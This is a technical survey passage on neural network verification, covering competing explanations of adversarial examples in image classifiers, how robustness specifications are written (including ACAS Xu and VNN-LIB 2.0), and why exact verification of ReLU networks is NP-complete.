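Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary ones. Greater robustness therefore came with more linearity, which seems to conflict with the idea that networks are "too linear". It doesn't contradict Goodfellow's formula, in which a linear score with small weights is safe. Robustness there depends on whether $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ exceeds the lead of the correct class, which linearity alone doesn't determine.

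### Boundaries tilted where the data hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin objected to the argument from dimension because adding pixels may increase the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ as much as it increases the shift an attacker can cause. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

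Enlarging an image mostly repeats information it already contains, so the ordinary score and the change an attacker can make to it grow together. In the random networks, the weights are unrelated to the image, so their contributions to the ordinary score mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them all add up. High dimension helps the attacker to the extent that contributions to the ordinary score cancel.

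Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so moving an image to the decision boundary only turns the right half grey. A person would also call the result halfway between the classes.

The boundary tilting explanation starts with the observation that real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. They hardly vary in some directions, so training only weakly constrains the boundary's angle. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 on the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is random with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both classes. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ makes no errors, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from each class centre. A second classifier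 uses the sign of $x_1 + 100x_2$. The added term is usually about 0.1, so hardly any point changes class. But the boundary is now tilted and lies only about 0.01 from each centre, so a step of about that length, almost entirely along $x_2$, can cause an error.

Such a step is ten standard deviations long in a direction where the data barely vary, so a test set would almost never reveal the problem. Tanay and Griffin showed that, in the linear case, tilting the classifier in this way can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong with almost no loss of accuracy. They found that weak regularisation (a small penalty on complicated or large-weight solutions) lets a classifier overfit by tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

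Overfitting cannot be the whole story in deep networks, however, because enlarged perturbations often fooled networks trained on different images in the 2013 experiments.

### Predictive features that people do not see

With a small change, the last example supports a different explanation. Suppose the second coordinate averages +0.005 in one class and −0.005 in the other, still with a standard deviation of 0.001. It now identifies the class almost perfectly, so it is useful to a classifier. But a shift of 0.01, which is tiny compared with the first coordinate, turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other.

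Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

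It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using non-robust features.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. A picture of a cat might still look like a cat but have the label "ship". They then trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

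| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the altered images might contain faint traces of features that people can see, and a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. The result with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because every cat has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what cats look like would get real cats wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something in the perturbations that also occurs in real images of the target class.

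Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set by altering unrelated images until each produced nearly the same last-hidden-layer activations in an adversarially trained network as an original training image did. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a substantially robust network. When they made the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but close to zero robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the data must account for some of the vulnerability.

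Shared features would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

However, some adversarial examples do not rely on useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as a separate kind, "adversarial bugs". So the mislabelled images are strong evidence that networks learn useful non-robust features, but not that every attack relies on them.

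### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations don't depend on how networks learn. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier assigns a sizeable share of them to each class, nearly every input lies close to a boundary between classes. The related theorem on normally distributed inputs shows that if a classifier gets any 1% of them wrong, most inputs lie close to an error.

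The geometric argument works only if the model makes some ordinary errors or has a misplaced boundary, because being close to a correctly placed boundary is harmless. Real images are also not spread over a sphere. Montanari and Wu object that geometry explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them.

### Interference between features

The last explanation places the cause inside the network, in superposition. When feature directions overlap, the readout of feature $j$ is

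$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction. The sum is the interference, which stays small while few features are present, but an attacker can change many of them at once. With 200 overlaps of size 0.1, a change of 0.05 in each feature, always with the right sign, moves the readout by 1, as much as if feature $j$ itself had appeared. This is Goodfellow's sum again, with overlaps between features in place of weights on pixels. Superposition is therefore less a rival to the linear explanation than a suggestion about where the dangerous weights come from.

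*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but left open whether this holds for practical ones. Gorton and Lewis followed it up by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied the sparsity of the data because sparser features lead to more superposition. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, but vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the ordinary network they examined had about twice the average interference of its adversarially trained counterpart.

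Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition because they could think of no other reason for the improvement. But a more robust network may respond to fewer details of an image. Its activations could then vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

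Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task whose correct answer they could recompute after every attack. Each class has its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into $m$ numbers through a matrix $W_e$ and then reads off a score for each of $k$ classes, using a vector $w_c$ for class $c$. The best Euclidean perturbation for raising the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

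$$\delta \propto W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_t - w_s).$$

PGD attacks matched this formula with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. A close match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. More informatively, when $m$ equalled $k$ and every class could therefore have its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. An attack could still change the predicted class, but only by changing the correct answer too.

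Whether an attack transferred between networks depended on how their overlaps were arranged. With independent inputs, each network learned its own arrangement, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. Strongly correlated inputs made every network learn nearly the same arrangement, and the rate rose to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used only the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Attacks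 also succeeded on the ten-dimensional network, so overlap between class directions probably explains little about its vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers, which this test could not detect, might still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

### Different predictions and their consequences for proofs

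The explanations overlap, but they differ over what ought to make a network safer, and each leaves something out.

| Explanation | What should reduce vulnerability | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Smaller summed weights, or a less linear model | Robust networks have fewer linear pieces, not more |
| Boundary tilting | Stronger regularisation | Attacks transfer between networks trained on different images |
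| Non-robust features | Training data without these features | Some attacks do not use them, and random networks have learned none |
| High-dimensional geometry | Fewer ordinary errors | One gradient step is often enough to find an error |
| Superposition | More dimensions for each feature | Attacks succeed where class directions overlap little |

Random networks are an especially useful test case because they have neither learned features nor overfitted any data, yet a small change to the input still changes their output. But they have no correct labels, so the theorem shows that they are sensitive to small changes, not that they make errors. The experiment with altered training images suggests that the data matters, since changing only the data changed the robustness. It seems likely that a high-dimensional, locally steep function is enough to allow attacks, and that the data and the arrangement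 of features influence which attacks work on a trained network.

For a linear classifier, the attack formula can also prove robustness. If the absolute value of the score exceeds $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, no permitted perturbation can change the class, and checking this takes a fraction of a second. The same check would work for a ReLU network if no unit switched within ε of the image. Units switch often along the lines Sotoudeh and Thakur examined, so a verifier has to allow for pieces with quite different slopes. They also found that robust networks have fewer pieces, which suggests that the networks most worth verifying may also be easier to verify.

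If Ilyas and colleagues are right, local robustness is a requirement that people add to what the training labels contain, and a network that fails it may be using patterns that really do predict the label. They also conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes, which would make it harder to divide a proof into steps about recognisable concepts. Boundary tilting raises a related difficulty, because most points within ε of an image differ from it in ways that real images never do. The training data therefore do little to determine how the network will treat these points, but a proof of local robustness has to cover them all.

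Under superposition, a lemma showing that a network reads a feature correctly would have to bound the worst-case combined interference from all the other features. In the example with 200 overlaps, changes with random signs would typically move the readout by only 0.07, but the proof has to allow for a change of 1.

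## Stating the property to be proved

A specification for a pedestrian detector needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The condition, that the score for "pedestrian" must exceed every other score, is easy to write. The set of inputs is hard to define because it must contain all the images that show a pedestrian and no others, and a verifier needs it written as constraints on pixel values.

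A pedestrian can stand anywhere in the picture, wear any colour and be half hidden by a parked car, so almost any pixel can have almost any value whether or not a pedestrian is present. Only the pattern across many pixels shows whether there is one, and a formula that identified the right patterns would itself be a pedestrian detector.

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) described stating the property to be proved as the main difficulty with image classifiers, whose ideal behaviour is to agree with people. They assumed instead that each image is surrounded by a region in which a person would give every image the same class. They admitted that this region is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely.

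### Local and global robustness

Local robustness requires the network to give the same class to every image within ε of a known image $x_0$. In the max norm, these images form a box, so the constraint on each pixel is simply that it stay within ε of its original value. A person has to supply only a labelled image and a value for ε.

No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this property around every possible image, so the property has to specify $x_0$. Suppose a network classifies one MNIST image as 3 and another as 7, and we fade the first into the second in ten equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 1 overall, so no step changes a pixel by more than 0.1. The class differs between the start and the end, so at least one step must change it, and the image just before that step is not robust at ε = 0.1. With enough steps, the same argument works for any ε above 0. The scores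 are continuous, so the class changes where two of them tie, which is reasonable for a blend of a 3 and a 7.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one input, from global notions that concern a population of inputs. A classifier can satisfy a global property only if the property exempts images on which classes nearly tie. For example, we could require that whenever $\|x - x'\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ and class $c$ leads every other class by more than κ at $x$, class $c$ also wins at $x'$. A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies this if κ is at least $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$. But with the bound of 790,000 for AlexNet, and ε equal to one 8-bit step in one pixel, κ would have to be about 4,400 for this bound to guarantee the property, which would be true but useless if no image has a lead that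 large.

### How far real images lie from the proved regions

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the usual approach "data as specification", because it covers only inputs close to known images. They found that, for every digit in MNIST, even the two closest images of that digit were much more than 0.05 apart in the max norm. The largest ε in the 2021 verification contest was 0.05, so proving robustness around every training image at that ε would cover essentially none of the test images.

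A larger ε does not solve the problem. In one example, the training image closest to a test image of a handwritten 1 had an adversarial example only 0.2 away, which the network classified as an 8. The test image was further away than that, so no box around the training image could both contain the test image and be verified.

The max norm exaggerates these distances, since making a stroke one pixel thicker can turn a blank pixel into ink and produce a distance near 1. But the norm is part of the specification, so this is a fault in the specification. We could also run a verifier on each new image as it arrives, so that the proof covers the image being classified. But nobody has labelled that image, so the proof would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

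### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the set of inputs by which of the network's hidden units are active. For each digit, they recorded how often each unit was active on that digit's training images. Units that were active for at least a share δ of the images went into a set $A$, and units that were active for at most $1 - \delta$ went into a set $D$. An input follows the digit's activation pattern if every unit in $A$ is active and every unit in $D$ is inactive. The property to prove is that the network assigns the digit's class to every input that follows the pattern, however far the input is from any training image.

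With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved this over the whole input space, but only for the digit 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84%, and no test image of another digit follows it. The abstract gives 84% as a figure for MNIST, but it applies only to 1s. For all ten digits together, the patterns cover 78% of the test images. The pattern for 9 fails in at least one network, where Marabou found an input that follows it but is classified as a 4.

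A proof can also combine a pattern with a box, so that it covers only the images in the box that follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples at small ε. With the patterns added, they proved six of the images robust at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they proved robustness for three of seven images at ε = 0.12, ten times the original ε, though each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

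These regions are larger because they leave out many of the dangerous inputs. If an attack switches a single unit in the pattern, the altered image no longer meets the condition and the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also relates the network's hidden units to its predicted class, so it doesn't show that inputs following the pattern look like 1s. The evidence for that is a count on test images, not a proof.

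### Small changes that alter the correct label

Local robustness assumes that every image in the box should have the same label as the image at its centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, a program found the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide a change of at most ε per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

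| Largest change per pixel | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then examined a network with a proof of robustness. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the proof guarantees that the network returns the correct label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images altered by the program, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with the human raters on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). It agreed with the raters on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer for images that people now see as a different digit.

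An ε of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust around images of two different digits. But the problem already appeared at 0.3. On altered images that had changed human raters' answers, an undefended network agreed with the raters 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that ε never agreed with them.

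A smaller ε reduces this problem but leaves more harmless changes outside the guarantee. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label after the replacement but not after the noise, so no single ε is right for both.

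A better measure of distance could in principle separate the two, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by taking one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original classification task, so using it does not avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian.

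### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

The mismatch can also make a network look worse than it is. If a handwritten 0 already resembles a 6, a verifier may report a small change that makes the network classify it as a 6, though a person might accept either label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest. They used three MNIST networks with ε of 0.03 and 0.05, and three CIFAR-10 networks with ε of 0.03. There were too many counterexamples to check by hand, so they used a group of other classifiers instead and accepted any label that about 30% of the group gave.

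The reported share of false positives, counterexamples for which the network's new answer was acceptable, is 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. These percentages match only the first set of results for each dataset. Pooling all the results gives 5.7% and 3.4%, respectively.

They then checked the first MNIST set by hand. By their counts, 79 of 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were false positives, although they state 12.86%. The vote had correctly identified only 35 of the 79. When they changed the property to allow any label that the group accepted for the original image, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%. Judging an ambiguous digit is partly subjective, but even at the higher figure, nearly nine in ten counterexamples were real mistakes. Local robustness is therefore a reasonable test for errors at these small values of ε, even though it is a poor definition of correctness.

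### A system whose inputs have physical meaning

Specifications are easier to write if the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, in feet
- the direction θ of the other aircraft, relative to the drone's own heading
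- the other aircraft's heading ψ, also relative to the drone's own
- the speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ of the drone and the other aircraft, in feet per second.

The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues listed ten properties of these networks in their paper on Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. One of the properties concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. With angles in radians, its precondition is

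$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad |\theta| \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An engineer can read this property and question whether 1,800 feet is the right limit, because distance is a familiar quantity. But the property covers only a small part of safe behaviour. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so it applies only when they are less than a second from meeting. It also permits any of the four turns, including one that is too weak to help. A full account of safe behaviour would need many such properties, though each would have a clear meaning.

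### Conditions on concepts

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and its orientation there. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right, but the network's input is an image, with no variable for the direction of the road.

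If one hidden unit reliably indicated "road bends right", the precondition could require a high value for that unit. The evidence on single units gives little reason to expect one, so Cheng and colleagues trained an additional small classifier, which they call a characteriser, on images that people had labelled. It takes the activation vector of a layer near the output as input and predicts whether the road bends right.

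Let $h$ be the characteriser, $g$ the layers of the original network after the chosen layer, and $S$ a set of possible activation vectors for that layer. The verifier looks for a vector $v$ such that

$$v \in S, \qquad h(v) = 1, \qquad g(v) \text{ steers far to the left}.$$

If no activation vector in $S$ makes the characteriser output yes and the network steer far left, then no image with an activation vector in $S$ can do so. The verifier does not have to analyse the earlier layers or the pixels, which makes the problem much smaller.

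The proof depends on the choice of $S$. If $S$ contains every vector, the verifier may find counterexamples that no road image could produce. Cheng and colleagues instead limited $S$ to the range of values each unit took on the training images, and sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring units in the same way. Their proof assumes that new images produce values within these limits, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever an image produces values outside them.

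The proof also leaves out any image of a right bend that the characteriser misses, whereas a straight road mistaken for a right bend only gives the verifier more cases to cover. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it, and they claim a guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$. This figure can make the proof's coverage of right bends sound better than it is. Suppose 10% of images show a right bend and the characteriser misses one in twenty of them. Then γ is 0.5%, which gives a guarantee of 99.5% over all images, but the proof leaves out 5% of the right bends. γ is also estimated from labelled images, so it may be wrong for roads unlike those in the data, which came from one stretch of a German motorway.

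The errors that the proof misses may also be the most dangerous. The characteriser and the steering output use the same activation vector. If the earlier layers misclassify a right bend as a left one, the characteriser will probably output no and the network will steer left, but the theorem will still be true. The proof establishes only that the last layers respond sensibly to what the earlier layers have recognised.

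Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far left, subject to these conditions. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other concepts, they could not train a useful characteriser. One for traffic in neighbouring lanes was about as accurate as a coin toss, probably because the late layers had discarded information not needed for steering.

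### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Verifiers need specifications in a common language, and most use VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property, so the property holds if no input satisfies the query. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX format.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it also lacked a formal definition of its syntax and of what a query means. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out its theory in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They define its grammar formally, give each query an exact meaning, and use Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs, to check the standard for consistency. A query must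 now also state the number type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point.

The new version can express several kinds of property that version 1.0 could not state directly:

- **Two runs of one network.** Global robustness compares the outputs for two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. So does monotonicity, the property that raising a certain input never lowers the output.
- **Different networks.** A query can compare a network with a retrained or compressed version of itself.
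- **Several inputs and outputs.** A network might take an image together with other data about it, for example, and return both a class and the position of an object.
- **Hidden layers.** A query can constrain the value of any unit. This is enough to write an activation pattern, or to connect a characteriser to the layer it reads.

Before version 2.0, researchers who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into one file, so the file they verified was not the one in use. Merging also prevented the verifier from reusing results from one copy when analysing the other. Roy and colleagues expect such reuse to make verification much more efficient.

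Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest had a version 2.0 specification. The tools could handle most of these, and used version 1.0 when they did not support a construct. A query can now require that a hidden unit exceed 0.5, but experiments are still needed to determine whether that unit represents "road bends right".

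## Why exact verification is intractable in the worst case

Once a property is written as a query, a verifier has to decide whether any input satisfies the query. For ReLU networks over the real numbers, exact methods can always find the right answer, but every known one needs exponential time on some networks. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

### What NP-completeness means

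Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An $n^3$ algorithm takes 8 times as long when the size doubles, while a $2^n$ algorithm takes 1,024 times as long when the size grows by only ten.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether a logical formula with $n$ variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Anyone can check a proposed choice of values quickly, but finding one that works may mean trying all $2^n$ choices.

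A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers think none exists, but this is unproved.

In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in both halves of the argument and repaired them without changing the conclusion.

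### One linear program for each activation pattern

Suppose we fix in advance whether each ReLU in the network is active or inactive. For a unit that receives $z$ and returns $h$, the two choices give

$$\text{active: } z \ge 0,\ h = z, \qquad\qquad \text{inactive: } z \le 0,\ h = 0.$$

These conditions are linear, as are the rest of the network, the limits on the inputs and the usual conditions on the outputs. Checking whether a counterexample with this activation pattern exists therefore means solving a linear program, which is a search for a point that satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the pattern can serve as the short evidence needed to show that the problem is in NP.

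The network for the maximum of two numbers has three ReLUs, which receive $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. We want to know whether its output can exceed 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The second ReLU always passes on its input and the third always returns 0, so only the first can be either active or inactive. The output is $x_1$ when the first ReLU is active and $x_2$ when it is inactive. Neither can exceed 1, so two linear programs, one for each case, are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

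With $n$ undecided ReLUs, there are up to $2^n$ activation patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second, solving one linear program for each, would need about $5 \times 10^{63}$ times the age of the universe to check them all.

Most of these patterns never occur, however. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and its ReLUs form six layers of 50. Each ReLU in the first layer switches at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most

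$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, compared with $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$ conceivable patterns. Within each region, the next layer again receives linear functions of the five inputs, so it can split the region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Six layers therefore allow at most about $2 \times 10^{38}$ patterns. That is still far too many to list, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers, this bound grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. It is little help with an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs.

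Katz and colleagues used a counterexample itself as the short evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange point out that an input is a list of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so it might not be short. Using the activation pattern as evidence avoids this problem. It also fills the gap in the original argument, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution that can be written in polynomially many digits.

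### Turning a logical formula into a network

To prove that the problem is NP-hard, we translate logical formulas into networks. Consider

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or } c).$$

Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not $a$" becomes $1 - a$. The first bracket, or clause, becomes

$$C_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

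which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Substituting $1 - a$ and $1 - b$ in the same expression gives the second clause:

$$C_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1).$$

The formula is true when $C_1 + C_2 = 2$. But the inputs of a network can also be fractions, which don't correspond to true or false. Sälzer and Lange exclude them by adding another output for each input:

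$$\mathrm{bool}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12.$$

This equals $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The query is whether some input gives $C_1 + C_2 = 2$ and makes all three bool outputs zero.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | bool outputs | Satisfies the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | No, the first clause is false |
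| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No, the second clause is false |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 | −½, −½, 0 | No, two inputs are fractions |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-term clauses can be true, is one of the standard NP-complete problems. Translating a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a verification query is quick because the network needs only $2n + m$ ReLUs. An efficient algorithm for all such queries would therefore also solve 3SAT efficiently.

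The original proof used a different test for fractions, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \epsilon - 1)$ with a small constant $\epsilon$. Its result was supposed to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$ only if $x$ was close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it does so for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The mistake is serious because if every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and the network accepts every formula, even a contradictory one. In the extended version of their paper, Katz and colleagues corrected this half of the proof but not the half about membership in NP.

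### Hardness in small networks and ordinary properties

A network built from a logic puzzle may seem too contrived to matter. But Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the formula above, their construction gives

$$y = |a - \tfrac12| + |b - \tfrac12| + |c - \tfrac12| - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1),$$

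where each absolute value takes two ReLUs, for a total of eight. For inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 1.5, and they reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1. The last two terms can only lower the total. The output therefore reaches 1.5 exactly when the inputs make the formula true.

We can turn this into a question about local robustness. Let $y$ be the score of one class and give a second class a constant score of 1.5. At the centre of the cube, where every input is ½, $y$ is 0 and the second class wins. Every point of the cube is within a max-norm distance of ½ from the centre, so the network is robust at the centre for ε = ½ exactly when no assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies the formula. Rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other ε. Even local robustness, the most common specification, is therefore hard to verify in the worst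 case.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if the weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). It also remains hard for pure ReLU networks in which each unit receives at most two nonzero inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however, the number of linear programs is also bounded, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

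### The length of a proof

These results concern the search for a counterexample. To prove a property, a verifier must show that no counterexample exists, and Bollig notes that this reversed question is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has short evidence.

Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may grow exponentially with the number of units, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. They work with the verifier Marabou, which can record its proof as a tree. It often has to split a problem into two cases, one where a ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and each case needs its own branch.

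A better proof format could shorten many of these proofs, but probably not all. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers believe, no format gives every true property a proof that is polynomial in length and quick to check. Elboher and colleagues propose merging similar units to form a smaller network, verifying that network, and proving that its possible outputs include those of the original. They expect this to make proofs considerably smaller but had not yet measured the effect.

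### How Reluplex postpones the choice

Reluplex is designed to avoid fixing the state of each ReLU until necessary. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts with values for all the variables and repeatedly adjusts those that violate a constraint. Reluplex treats the input $z$ and output $h$ of each ReLU as separate variables and allows their values to temporarily violate $h = \max(0, z)$.

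Suppose Reluplex has assigned a ReLU the input $z = -1$ and the output $h = 2$. The output should be 0, so Reluplex can change $h$ to 0 or $z$ to 2, and then adjust the other variables to match. If it gets every ReLU's output to match its input, it has found a counterexample. If the linear constraints contradict one another before it has set the remaining ReLUs to active or inactive, it can rule out every pattern of those ReLUs at once.

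These repairs could go on forever, so Reluplex sometimes has to split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to convolutional networks, describes such splits as often unnecessary. In the worst case, however, Reluplex has to split on every ReLU, which brings back the exponential number of patterns. Even so, Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

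Another exact approach keeps the choice between active and inactive as a variable $t$ that must equal 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange describe the constraints for one unit:

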